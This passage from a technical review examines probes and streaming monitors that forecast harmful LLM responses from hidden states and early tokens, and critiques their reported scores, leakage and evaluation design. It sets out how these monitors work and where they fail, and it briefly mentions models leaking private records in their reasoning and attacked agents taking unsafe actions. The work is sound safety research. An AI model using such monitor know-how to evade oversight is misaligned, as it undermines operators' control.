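- RoBERTa calls every response safe. It finds no harmful response, so its F1 for that class is 0. For the safe class, F1 is 186/187 = 0.9947. The average is 0.4973.
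- ForeSight catches the harmful response and raises one false alarm. Its F1 is 2/3 = 0.6667 for the harmful class and 184/185 = 0.9946 for the safe class. The average is 0.8306.

There can't have been two harmful responses, because RoBERTa caught none and made only one error. ForeSight's scores alone would also fit two, with one caught, one missed and no false alarms.

The paper's appendix mostly supports this reading. Qwen3-8B gave 550 responses to HarmEval, of which the judges unanimously called 458 safe and 9 harmful. A fifth of those 467 responses would contain about two harmful ones, so finding only one is unsurprising.

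Wang and colleagues say they split the data 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets, which would put about 47 of the 467 responses in the test set. An accuracy of 98.94% is impossible with 47 responses, because a single error gives 97.87%. It is what a single error gives with 94 responses, which is a fifth of 467, rounded up. For both models, ForeSight's accuracies are consistent with a test set of a fifth of the data on every benchmark except ToxicChat.

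If Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of the data and tested on 20%, the test set must include the validation responses used to set the layer weights, which would be leakage. They may instead have trained on less than 80%, and we can't tell from the published scores which they did.

ForeSight caught the only harmful response it was tested on, which is very little evidence of how many it would catch in general. The exact 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Its F1 would have dropped to 49.5 if it had missed that response, and risen to 100 if it had avoided its one false alarm. The false-alarm rate is better measured, at 1 in 93, and is probably below 6%. The training and validation data contained at most eight harmful responses, so ForeSight also had very few harmful examples to learn from.

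We can reconstruct the counts in five other settings in the same way. RoBERTa never flags a response as harmful in these settings, so we can calculate the number of harmful test responses from its accuracy. We can then use ForeSight's accuracy and F1 to work out how many of them it detected.

| Model and benchmark | Harmful responses caught | False alarms on safe responses | Accuracy: ForeSight / never raising an alarm |
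|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmEval | 27 of 34 | 11 of 52 | 79.1% / 60.5% |
| Llama, S-Eval | 34 of 59 | 12 of 100 | 76.7% / 62.9% |
| Llama, WildJailbreak | 16 of 29 | 11 of 73 | 76.5% / 71.6% |
| Qwen, HarmEval | 1 of 1 | 1 of 93 | 98.9% / 98.9% |
| Qwen, S-Eval | 6 of 16 | 3 of 161 | 92.7% / 91.0% |
| Qwen, WildJailbreak | 12 of 21 | 10 of 88 | 82.6% / 80.7% |

The strongest evidence comes from Llama on HarmEval, even though its F1 is lower than Qwen's. ForeSight correctly flags 79% of the harmful responses there and wrongly flags 21% of the safe ones. Across all six settings, it flags 96 of 160 harmful responses, or 60%.

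F1 also depends on how common harmful responses are. In the Llama test on HarmEval, 40% of responses are harmful. If only 1% were, and ForeSight kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 96% of its alarms would be false. Its F1 would fall from 78.5 to about 47.5, slightly below that of a classifier that never raises an alarm.

Some of the paper's comparisons rest on differences of only a few responses. On HarmEval with Llama, the classifier gets 64 of 86 responses right when it uses the full hidden states, 66 after Wang and colleagues select entries, and 68 after they cluster them. The improvement from 64 to 68 could easily be due to chance.

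Some of the F1 scores don't seem comparable, because ForeSight's is averaged over both classes and Latent Guard's appears to cover only the harmful class. Wang and colleagues retrained Latent Guard on their labels, and for Qwen on HarmEval they report an accuracy of 97.87% and an F1 of 50.00. If that F1 covers only the harmful class, these numbers fit a detector that catches the one harmful response and raises two false alarms. Averaged over both classes, Latent Guard's F1 would be about 74.5, and ForeSight's lead would come from raising one fewer false alarm. The same correction helps ForeSight on CatQA with Llama, the only setting where Latent Guard has the higher reported F1, because it would lower Latent Guard's score from 70.5 to about 42.

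### What the first token adds to the prompt

A test on a related question with more data found a clear signal at the first token. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Their probe reads the last layer at the first thinking token and predicts whether the final answer will be a refusal. An answer counts as a refusal if at least three of four guard models label it as one, and as compliance otherwise, so the researchers don't have to discard disputed answers.

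The experiments used thousands of harmful and benign prompts and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of refusals and the share of compliant answers that the probe predicts correctly. A probe that always predicted the same outcome would score 50%, however rare the other outcome was. The reported scores range from 76% to 88%, with each prediction made by a probe trained on other examples.

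Ri and colleagues also trained a text classifier on the first thinking token alone, and it performed close to chance, so that token's text doesn't explain the probe's success. The prompt might explain it. When they trained probes at 20 points along the prompt, the signal was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end. Much of what a probe detects at the first token may therefore already be present at h(0).

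Wang and colleagues argue that the first token adds information, because their classifier is less accurate at h(0) than at h(1). But they trained it only at h(1), so it could do worse at h(0) simply because the hidden states there look different. A fair comparison would require training a separate classifier at each position.

ForeSight still seems to rely partly on how dangerous the request looks. Wang and colleagues report that its typical false alarms include safe or evasive replies to sensitive prompts.

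In a test of whether the score could also help prevent harm, the model resampled any first token that looked risky and continued from one with a lower score. Of 25 Llama responses that had been harmful, 17 became safe. We don't know how many would have become safe with ordinary resampling, because the experiment didn't include that comparison.

The design supports the claim that hidden states at the first token help predict whether a response will be harmful, at least for Llama and for responses on which the judges agree. The benchmarks consist largely of harmful or adversarial requests, so ForeSight couldn't have done as well as it did on HarmEval just by detecting harmful requests. It may still have learned which kinds of harmful request Llama tends to answer, and a text classifier given the request might learn the same thing.

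## Measuring the risk of a prefix by sampling its continuations

ForeSight learns from the judges' verdict on the one response that followed each first token. If the model samples its tokens at random, the same prefix (the prompt plus the response tokens so far) could have led to a different response and verdict. Suppose a model has started its answer to the question about the locked car with "Here are some steps", and 30 of 100 continuations would be unsafe. The recording contains only one of these continuations, so its label is 0 or 1, but the best forecast of the risk at that point is 0.3.

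We can call this probability the risk of the prefix:

r = P(the judge labels the finished response unsafe, given the prefix)

Each new token can raise or lower the risk, which becomes either 0 or 1 when the response ends. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) tracked such probabilities token by token in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and found evidence that a single sampled token can change the outcome. However, the current risk always equals the average risk after the next token, with the possible tokens weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the next token is equally likely to bring the risk to 0.1 or 0.5, the current risk is 0.3.

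Researchers often copy a response's label to every prefix of that response. The copied labels are noisy but right on average if similar prefixes occur many times in the training data with randomly sampled endings, because the forecast that minimises the usual training loss is then the share that ended unsafely, which is r. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) are therefore a bit too strong in their objection, in *Predict, Don't React*, that copying marks neutral openings such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they occur in an unsafe response. Copied labels do mislead a detector if the responses come from another model, or if the researchers have balanced the safe and unsafe ones.

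Sampling several continuations of a prefix makes the estimate of its risk less noisy. For a prefix with a risk of 0.3, the label of a single continuation has a standard deviation of 0.46, while the fraction of eight continuations that are unsafe has a standard deviation of 0.16.

### SingProbe's forecasts from safe prefixes

SingProbe, from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, reads hidden states from three layers of a model and outputs a score for unsafe content at every response token. It adds less than 0.5% to the time per token. Most of its training data have only one label per response, so the training loss gives each token a weight proportional to

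exp(β × p(t) / T)

where p(t) is the probe's current probability of "unsafe" at token t, and β and T control how uneven the weights are. In an unsafe response, a harmless opening gets a low p(t) and therefore little weight, so the copied label does less damage there. This training doesn't make the score equal r, but the score could still rise and fall with it.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* tests this on Ling-3.0-flash, one of Ant Group's own models, with 500 prefixes. Each is a request followed by the opening of a response in which annotation had found nothing unsafe. For each prefix, the researchers recorded the score at the last token, sampled eight continuations, and used a separate guard model, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B, to judge each continuation. They grouped the prefixes by score and calculated the share of unsafe continuations in each group.

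About 12% of the 4,000 continuations were unsafe. The share was 2% in the group with the lowest scores, and 8%, 14%, 16%, 20% and 43% in the five groups with the highest scores. These are group averages, so we can't tell from them how much the risk varies among prefixes with similar scores.

Recording the score first keeps the labels from influencing it, but the score could still depend on the request, and the experiment has no prompt-only baseline. The request probably explains some of the relation between score and risk, but recognising which examples were originally unsafe can't explain all of it. Of the 500 prefixes, 350 came from unsafe examples and 150 from safe ones. Even if every unsafe continuation came from those 350, their average risk would be only about 17%, well below the 43% in the top group. As with ForeSight, the score may still partly reflect which kinds of harmful request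 the model tends to answer.

The same calculation shows how misleading copied labels can be. They would have put a 1 on all 350 prefixes from unsafe examples, when at most 17% of the new continuations were unsafe. (Part of the difference may be that Ling-3.0-flash is safer than whatever wrote the original responses.)

### Stopping the riskiest branches

If the score forecasts risk, an operator could generate several versions of the next few sentences and continue only the ones with low scores. The researchers tested this on 16 prefixes for which three to five of the first eight continuations had been unsafe. From each prefix, they sampled 24 different chunks of 64 tokens, which gave 384 branches. They recorded the score at the end of each chunk, then sampled eight continuations per branch, for a total of 3,072 judged continuations.

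| Branches removed | Unsafe continuations among the rest |
|---|---|
| Any share, at random | about 76% |
| The 50% with the highest scores | 53% |
| The 90% with the highest scores | about 22% |

The researchers compare this with an "oracle" that removes the branches whose continuations turned out worst. SingProbe matches the oracle when both remove half the branches, but so many branches were almost certain to produce unsafe continuations that it could do this without ranking the others well. The average unsafe rate fell from 76% to 53%, which means about 99% of the continuations from the removed half were unsafe. When 90% of branches are removed, the oracle gets close to 0%, but it chooses branches using the same eight verdicts per branch that are then used to score it. A branch with a true risk of 0.2 has a 17% chance of producing eight safe continuations, so part of the oracle's lead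 is luck.

A branch that is almost certain to end badly may already contain something harmful. The first experiment used prefixes with safe openings, but the researchers don't report checking whether the branches were still safe after another 64 tokens. The pruning result may therefore reflect both early warning and the detection of failures already under way.

The 76% is also oddly high, because the 16 prefixes initially had between 38% and 63% unsafe continuations, and sampling a chunk before continuing shouldn't change the average risk. Chance probably doesn't explain the increase, since prefixes chosen for having unusually many unsafe continuations should tend to have fewer when sampled again. The requirement that the 24 chunks be different may have caused it by giving rare openings more weight than they have in ordinary sampling.

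Pruning also takes a lot of compute. An operator who followed the 90% rule would generate 1,536 tokens for each request and keep two or three of the 24 chunks.

### Training on the sampled risk

SingProbe's researchers sampled continuations only to test a finished probe. StreamGuard, the guard model in *Predict, Don't React*, trains on them. Its target for a prefix is the expected harm of likely continuations, which Kavumba and colleagues estimate as

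v = (1/M) × (sum of the judge's scores for M continuations)

StreamGuard samples M = 16 continuations of each prefix, four from each of four Llama and Qwen models, and uses a guard model to judge them. The last token of the response gets the response's actual label instead of an estimate from continuations. A guard that looks for the first unsafe words may pass the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must", because the prefix contains no instructions yet. StreamGuard should give it a high score, since most ways of finishing the sentence are harmful.

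StreamGuard reads only text, so it can monitor models whose hidden states are unavailable. Its largest version averages an F1 of 81.9 on unsafe responses, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard trained to identify where a response first becomes unsafe. StreamGuard also raises more alarms by the end of the first unsafe sentence. But the two guards differ in base model and training data as well as training target. None of the paper's ablations (tests that change one part of the method) replaces the sampled risks with copied labels, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from forecasting.

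When Kavumba and colleagues used the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average, the guard caught 95.1% of unsafe responses in time, up from 92.6%, but false alarms on a set of difficult safe responses rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. A prefix with a risk of only 0.1 has an 81% chance of producing at least one unsafe continuation in 16, so using the maximum labels most such prefixes as dangerous.

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the risk from the probabilities that the model assigns to its first few tokens. At each step, it averages the vectors of the 50 most probable tokens, weighted by probability. It passes these averages and the prompt to a fine-tuned language model, which outputs a risk between 0 and 1. The averages can show that the model nearly wrote something else, and a detector can use them without leakage.

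The training target is the unsafe share of 16 continuations from the monitored model itself. Huang and colleagues also use this share in testing, through the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the sampled share. Lower is better. These are results for Qwen3-8B after ten tokens, on prompts from a dataset called PKU:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| ProbGuard | 0.014 |
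| Same target, using the sampled tokens instead of probabilities | 0.016 |
| Same target, using hidden states | 0.089 |
| Best existing detector (Qwen3Guard-Stream) | 0.115 |
| Linear probe from the main comparison | 0.548 |

The linear probe in the last row has a Brier score above 0.25, the most that always answering 0.5 can give, so it is clearly not estimating this risk. Training on the sampled shares probably accounts for much of the improvement from 0.548 to 0.089, so ProbGuard's lead over the existing detectors is weak evidence for using token probabilities. Comparing token probabilities with the sampled tokens is a better test, and it shows a small advantage for Qwen3-8B and a somewhat larger one for Llama3-8B (0.023 against 0.029).

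Hidden states perform worst of the three inputs here, but the comparison may be unfair because ProbGuard has eight billion parameters, while the hidden-state version is a probe and probably far smaller.

### Why a perfect forecast can score only 0.80

Most studies use one response per prefix and report an AUROC against that response's label. The randomness of sampling then limits the AUROC that any valid detector can reach.

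Suppose there are 1,000 prefixes, half with a risk of 0.2 and half with a risk of 0.8, and the detector knows every risk exactly. The model samples one response from each prefix. On average, the low-risk prefixes give 100 unsafe responses and 400 safe ones, and the high-risk prefixes give 400 unsafe and 100 safe. The AUROC compares a random unsafe response with a random safe one:

| Unsafe response comes from | Safe response comes from | Probability | Detector's ranking |
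|---|---|---|---|
| high-risk prefix | low-risk prefix | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | correct |
| high-risk prefix | high-risk prefix | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | tie |
| low-risk prefix | low-risk prefix | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | tie |
| low-risk prefix | high-risk prefix | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | wrong |

Ties count half, so

AUROC = 0.64 + ½ × (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.80

No valid detector can do better on average than one that ranks prefixes by their risk. If two prefixes have risks r₁ > r₂, the chance that the first ends unsafely and the second safely is r₁(1 − r₂), and the chance of the reverse is r₂(1 − r₁). The difference, r₁ − r₂, is positive, so ranking the riskier prefix higher is more likely to be correct than ranking it lower. Once the prefix is fixed, the remaining draws are random, and nothing in the information set can help predict them.

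*Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) proves a general formula for this ceiling. It simplifies to

highest AUROC = (M − q²) / (2q(1 − q))

where q is the average risk and M is the average of the larger risk in a random pair of prefixes. In the example, q is 0.5. A quarter of pairs contain two low-risk prefixes, so M = 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65, and the formula again gives 0.40/0.50 = 0.80.

The ceiling on AUROC depends on how the risks are spread. In a medical simulation, *Risk prediction for individual patients* reports an AUROC of 0.67 when patients' risks follow a bell curve, 0.83 when they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.93 when most are near 0 or 1. For a language model, the ceiling usually rises during the response because each token resolves some of the uncertainty.

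Under greedy decoding, the prefix determines the rest of the response, so every risk is 0 or 1 and the formula gives a ceiling of 1. SafeSwitch's high scores come from greedy decoding, so this ceiling is no reason to doubt them.

### Scores above the ceiling

Suppose a researcher tests a detector on the 1,000 prefixes above and reports an AUROC of 0.95. With so many prefixes, luck can't plausibly explain a gap of 0.15. Either the estimate of the ceiling is wrong or the detector has benefited from information it shouldn't have.

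An indexing error can push a detector's score above the ceiling. If the next token is "Sorry" in every safe response and "Sure" in every unsafe one, a detector that accidentally reads one token too far will have an AUROC of 1. Discarding responses after seeing their labels can also inflate the score this way, because the remaining responses are no longer random continuations of their prefixes.

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) makes a similar argument about error rates. It estimates the lowest possible error by averaging the smaller of c and 1 − c across items, where c is the probability that an item belongs to the positive class. In our example, the estimate is 20%. A classifier with a test error below this estimate has probably overfitted to the test set.

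The AUROC test requires the risk of each test prefix. A researcher can estimate this risk as the share of sampled continuations that are unsafe, but these shares vary more than the true risks, so the estimated ceiling is too high. For example, if every prefix had a risk of exactly 0.5, no detector could be expected to score above 0.5. Shares based on eight continuations per prefix would differ by chance, however, and the formula would give a ceiling of about 0.70. The test will therefore miss some leaks, but a score clearly above even this inflated ceiling is more suspicious.

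Medical statisticians have a method that needs no extra sampling because it treats a model's predictions as the true risks. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* describes the result as the concordance (for two outcomes, the AUROC) expected if the model is valid. The result is only as reliable as the predictions, so an overconfident detector would make the estimate of its AUROC ceiling too high.

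A low AUROC is also harder to interpret without knowing the ceiling. A score of 0.78 would be close to the ceiling on the 1,000 prefixes above but mediocre under greedy decoding.

### Coarse estimates and sampling settings

Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of a single prefix's risk. Even if all eight are safe, the 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from 0 to 37%. Huang and colleagues compared risk estimates from smaller samples with estimates from 128 continuations of the same prefixes. With eight continuations, the typical error was 0.10, and 5.6% of prefixes moved to the other side of the alarm threshold. With 16, these figures fell to 0.07 and 3.6%. The noise matters less for averages over many prefixes, such as SingProbe's score groups, but it affects the Brier scores. An error of 0.07 adds about 0.005 to the Brier score when squared, so over a third of ProbGuard's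 score of 0.014 would remain even if its forecasts were perfect.

Sampling more continuations doesn't correct the judge's errors. ProbGuard's judge marks 5.8% of safe responses as unsafe, so a prefix with no risk would still appear to have a risk of about 6%.

The risk also depends on the sampling settings. Temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less common, and greedy decoding corresponds to a temperature of 0. Suppose a response will be unsafe if it opens with "Sure" and safe if it opens with "Sorry", and the model gives these openings probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80 at a temperature of 1.0, which Huang and colleagues used. The risk is then 0.20. It falls to 0.12 at a temperature of 0.7, which Kavumba and colleagues used, and to 0 under greedy decoding. ProbGuard also stops its continuations after 512 tokens, so it doesn't count any harm that would have come later.

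Which model writes the continuations can matter even more. When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard only on continuations from Llama 3 8B, it caught 93.8% of unsafe responses in time. With continuations from Qwen2.5 7B, it caught 85.9%, though it also raised slightly fewer false alarms. An operator who changes the model or its temperature has to measure the risks again, because the old alarm threshold may stop too many or too few responses.

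## A monitor that runs during decoding but is scored at the end

A monitor that runs at every token produces many scores per response, so researchers have to choose which to evaluate. *AERIC* (May 2026) describes a monitor that computes a new score before each token of the response, and presents it as a way to catch harm before the user sees it. However, the headline results use the last score of each response, which comes too late to prevent the harm.

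### Three scores and a running average

The monitor is designed to detect harm that isn't apparent from single words, such as a supportive reply that drifts towards encouraging self-harm. At each step it reads one hidden state in the eighth layer from the top of Qwen3-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. It compresses this state to 128 numbers and passes them to three linear classifiers, called heads. Each head has 128 weights and a constant, so the monitor has only 387 trained parameters.

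The hazard head estimates whether harm is about to begin. Its score and training label are

f(t) = w_f·h(t) + b_f

z(t) = 1 if 0 ≤ o − t ≤ 16, and 0 otherwise

where o is the onset, the position of the first harmful token. Given how *AERIC* numbers its states, even the one at t = o comes before the model has processed any harmful text. The onsets come from FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, assigned its token labels with a heuristic, so some onsets may be misplaced.

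The support head measures evidence of a safe continuation. Its score, c(t), has the same form as f(t). It is trained to give high scores to safe, supportive or calming replies, and low scores to unsafe replies where harm is imminent or under way. Without it, the monitor might raise false alarms on replies that are emotionally intense but appropriate.

The residual head measures drift relative to the prompt. Before the reply begins, the software stores p, a summary of the prompt's hidden states. The score and its training loss are

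r(t) = w_r·(h(t) − p) + b_r

loss = max(0, 1 − r(unsafe) + r(safe))

Each training pair contains a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt. If the unsafe one scores 0.4 and the safe one 0.1, the loss is 0.7, and it reaches zero once the gap is at least 1. Because the head is linear, p cancels out when the scores are subtracted, so it has no effect on what the head learns. It matters only when the head is used, where it shifts all the scores for a given prompt by the same amount.

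The monitor combines the three scores and smooths the result:

g(t) = f(t) − α·c(t) + β·r(t)

m(t) = 0.3·g(t) + 0.7·m(t−1)

The monitor raises an alarm when its running average, m(t), reaches a fixed threshold, which is about 1.39 for Qwen3-8B in the main tests. If the previous average was 1.2 and the newest raw score is 2, the new average is 1.44, so the monitor raises an alarm.

### Why each alarm is valid

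The monitor uses only the newest hidden state, the stored prompt summary and its own previous average, all of which are available when it makes a prediction. The researchers fix the weights and the threshold beforehand, so the monitor does not use the hazard label when it runs.

The monitor also meets the same-pass condition, which *AERIC* imposes because frequent checks are otherwise slow. On 63 harmful prompts, with responses of up to 64 tokens, the monitor increased the average time by 2.3%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which processes each new token with its own four-billion-parameter model, increased it by 79%. WildGuard, which was built to judge complete text, increased it by 217% when run on the growing response every eight tokens.

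### What the AUROC of 0.7143 measures

*AERIC* reports AUROC on two sets of finished responses, using the final value of m for each response. DiaSafety has 1,094 test items from conversations where safety often depends on context, and Harmful Advice has 550.

| Detector | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| AERIC on Qwen3-8B | 0.7143 | 0.8582 |
| AERIC on Gemma-4-E4B | 0.7181 | 0.8287 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.6830 | 0.8219 |
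| WildGuard | 0.6855 | 0.6784 |

These results measure how well the monitor classifies finished text. The running average gives the newest raw score a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, and so on, so the last eight tokens carry about 94% of the weight in the final score. By then the model has processed nearly the whole response. The monitor could reach an AUROC of 0.8582 whether it can separate safe from unsafe advice after ten tokens or only in the last sentence.

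In use, the monitor raises an alarm when the running average crosses the threshold, even if the average later falls. Suppose the average for a harmful response peaks at 2.0 and ends at 0.5, while the average for a safe response never exceeds 0.9 and ends at 0.8. With a threshold of 1.39, the live monitor flags only the harmful response. An AUROC computed from the final scores counts the pair as an error because the safe response ends with the higher score.

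*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) also smooths a probe's token scores, but one of its tests counts a harmful text as missed only if the text's highest score stays below the threshold. This matches how a live alarm works, but the test still doesn't measure when the alarm would go off.

The contributions of the heads also suggest that the headline results depend on recognising harm that has already begun. The hazard label's formula returns it to 0 after the onset, so the hazard head is not trained to give high scores to text that is already harmful. Alone, it gets an AUROC of 0.687 on Harmful Advice. Adding the support head, whose training includes text from after the onset, raises this to 0.843, and adding the residual head raises it to 0.858. On DiaSafety, the three AUROCs are much closer together, at 0.684, 0.699 and 0.714.

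The monitored models also didn't write the DiaSafety responses. Sun, Xu and colleagues released the dataset with *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021), years before Qwen3-8B or Gemma 4 existed. The hidden states therefore come from a model processing a reply it might never have written itself.

### Alarms on harmful requests

The other results do measure action during decoding. The researchers gave each model 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and 584 from SocialHarmBench, and recorded when the monitor first raised an alarm. Using FineHarm data, they chose the alarm threshold that caught the most harmful responses within 16 tokens while flagging at most 10% of safe ones.

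"Tokens withheld" is the average number of answer tokens the user would not have seen if the alarm had stopped the response. The last column gives the best result among three guards (Qwen3Guard-Stream, WildGuard and ShieldGemma).

| Model and test set | Alarm within 8 tokens | Alarm within 64 tokens | Tokens withheld | Best other guard within 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HarmBench | 57.5% | 64.4% | 32.5 | 21.9% |
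| Gemma, HarmBench | 34.4% | 46.6% | 23.5 | 37.5% |
| Qwen, SocialHarmBench | 63.5% | 68.5% | 32.8 | 20.4% |
| Gemma, SocialHarmBench | 67.6% | 73.6% | 41.9 | 33.2% |

These alarms come early enough to be useful if they are right. But every request in both test sets is harmful, and *AERIC* reports no labels for the responses. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first token of every reply would score 100% in both alarm columns.

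For Qwen on HarmBench, 64.4% is 206 alarms. Suppose 200 of the 320 responses would have been unsafe (an invented number). Two very different monitors could then produce the same result:

| | Alarms on unsafe responses | Alarms on safe responses | Share triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative monitor | 180 of 200 | 26 of 120 | 64.4% |
| Uninformative monitor | 129 of 200 | 77 of 120 | 64.4% |

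A system prompt told the models to answer directly, without refusals or disclaimers. This probably made unsafe answers more common, but a model can still refuse or give a harmless reply.

The number of tokens withheld is also lower than expected. If every answer had run to the 128-token limit, the Qwen alarms in the first eight tokens on HarmBench would have withheld at least 69 tokens on average (0.575 × 120), but the reported average is 32.5. Either the count stops before 128 tokens, or many of the interrupted answers were short, as refusals often are.

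As with SingProbe, the monitor may mostly be recognising harmful requests. Between 74% and 93% of the alarms within the first 64 tokens came in the first eight, when the hidden states contain the whole request and very little of the answer. *AERIC* has no prompt-only baseline either.

The 10% limit also doesn't establish the false-alarm rate on these test sets. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) derives a bound for thresholds set on safe calibration examples, but the bound applies only to new safe examples from the same distribution. FineHarm's safe responses may differ considerably from safe answers to HarmBench requests. The limit also applies only to AERIC, since the other guards used their standard settings, so some of AERIC's lead could come from a more lenient threshold. In addition, a guard that raises no alarm when the model refuses is behaving correctly.

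*AERIC* describes its trigger results as a measure of withheld exposure rather than evidence of classification, and says that deciding what to do after an alarm is a separate problem.

### Testing the monitor before harm begins

To test the early-warning claim, we would need to know whether the monitor can distinguish responses that will become unsafe from those that won't, while both still look safe. One way to do this is as follows:

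1. Give the monitored model both harmful and benign requests, and sample several responses to each at the temperature used in deployment. Let every response finish, whatever the monitor does.
2. Have a judge label the finished responses, and mark the onset in each unsafe one.
3. Choose a few positions in advance, such as 8, 32 and 64 tokens. At each position, keep only the responses that are still running and contain nothing harmful so far.
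4. Compute the AUROC of the monitor's score at that position, with the responses that later become unsafe as the positive cases.

An invented example with 80 unsafe and 120 safe responses shows which ones remain:

| Position | Harm already begun | Ended safely | Still safe, unsafe later | Still running, safe to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 70 | 120 |
| 32 | 45 | 50 | 35 | 70 |
| 64 | 65 | 80 | 15 | 40 |

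The AUROC at position 32 compares the 35 responses with the 70. It excludes the 45 so that the monitor doesn't get credit for detecting harm that is already visible. It also excludes the 50 because they have no state at token 32, and carrying their final scores forward would let the monitor benefit from short refusals having ended. Later comparisons involve fewer and different responses, so a change in AUROC between positions doesn't necessarily mean the monitor has got better or worse.

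The researchers could also compare only responses to the same prompt. A score that depends on the prompt alone would then tie on every pair and get exactly 0.5, so anything above that must come from the response. *AERIC* uses greedy decoding, which gives one response per prompt, so its trigger tests don't allow this comparison. But the researchers already have the full answers from replaying the other guards on them. Labelling those answers would at least show how many alarms came before an unsafe response.

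The evaluation needs a baseline text classifier trained on the same prompt and opening tokens. Gao points out that a hidden state is a fixed function of the tokens, so it can only make their information easier for a small probe to use.

Other researchers have tried parts of this design on different problems. Oladri, Jawahar and Mohamed (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, tested probes at nine fixed token positions to predict whether a reasoning model would fail to reach an answer within its token budget. At 50 tokens, the AUROC was 0.615, which was 0.074 above a surface-statistics baseline. No single position gave a statistically significant advantage, but even this weak result is informative about early prediction.

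*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) compares 141 runs in which an AI agent was attacked and ended up taking an unsafe action with 99 in which the agent was attacked but stayed safe. AERIC's trigger tests lack this comparison. One test restricts the monitors to the two steps before the action. The researchers also found a leak in their own early results, where the prompts used to collect hidden states had included the agent's proposed tool calls and information about the attack.

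### Which tokens production monitors cover

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that Anthropic built to guard its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe's score at any moment covers the prompt and the response tokens so far, smoothed with a running average. If the score crosses a threshold, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries. AERIC's limit allows alarms on up to 10% of safe responses, which would be hard to accept in such a service without a second check.

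The tests of Anthropic's probe don't measure early warning either. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues graded the harmfulness of the whole response but counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point during generation, so a flag in the last sentence counted as much as one in the first. They acknowledge that this scoring may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

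The probe's training loss, like SingProbe's, lets it classify a harmless opening as harmless even if the response later becomes dangerous, so the probe isn't trained to give early warning. AERIC's hazard head instead learns to raise its score just before the response becomes dangerous.

Google DeepMind's published results for Gemini cover only probes on the prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their findings informed the probes Google has deployed against cyberattack requests, and leave probes on the model's output to future work. Several of the paper's probes use the highest running average over the whole text as their score. On a prompt, that score is ready before the model starts to answer, but on a response it would be final only after the last token.

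## Cutting the text before the answer

When a language model reasons in writing before it answers, a probe can use hundreds of tokens of reasoning, rather than just the prompt or the first token, and still make its prediction before the answer. To test such a probe, researchers cut the recorded response before the answer and give the probe only what precedes the cut. The result can depend heavily on where they cut.

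*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) uses probes to predict whether a model's answer will be correct, not whether it will be safe. The fourth version, from November 2026, documents errors in the earlier versions and repeats the main experiment with a better cut. The paper studies Ouro-RLTT, a small "looped" model that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. The probe combines states from three layers on all four passes, averaged over the tokens before the cut, so its score is ready only after the fourth pass.

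### From wrong answers to unsafe ones

The same problem arises when a model reasons before giving an unsafe answer. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of a model's reasoning to predict whether the final response would be safe or unsafe. On one set of harmful requests, the probe had an F1 of 69 for safe responses, while the best monitor that used only the text of the reasoning had 52. They also applied the probe at earlier points in the reasoning, and its F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end.

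Part of that rise could come from text that reveals the outcome. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) lists examples of what models write while thinking, including a flat refusal and an instruction for inserting malicious code. *SafeChain* (2025) judged reasoning and answers separately, and its figures imply that 95% of unsafe answers on one benchmark and 85% on another followed unsafe reasoning. However, 39% of the responses with unsafe reasoning on the first benchmark ended in a safe answer. Chan and colleagues also found that classifiers looking for harmful text in the reasoning predicted the answer's safety much less well than the probe did.

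If users can see the reasoning, an alarm raised before the answer may also come too late. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested whether models reveal protected personal records. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of complete replies revealed such records in the reasoning but not in the answer.

### Conclusions stated before the final-answer line

Kirin's first test uses Horizon Logic, a set of synthetic questions that each give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The prompt tells the model to end with a line starting "FINAL ANSWER:". Kirin cut each response at the first occurrence of that marker and trained a probe on the states before it. On 680 questions, text length and token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.652. Adding the hidden states raised it to 0.763.

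Cutting the text before the answer line often leaves the conclusion in, because the reasoning has already stated it. Kirin shows one response in which the reasoning ends with the conclusion that the statement is true, and the cut removes only the line with the matching letter.

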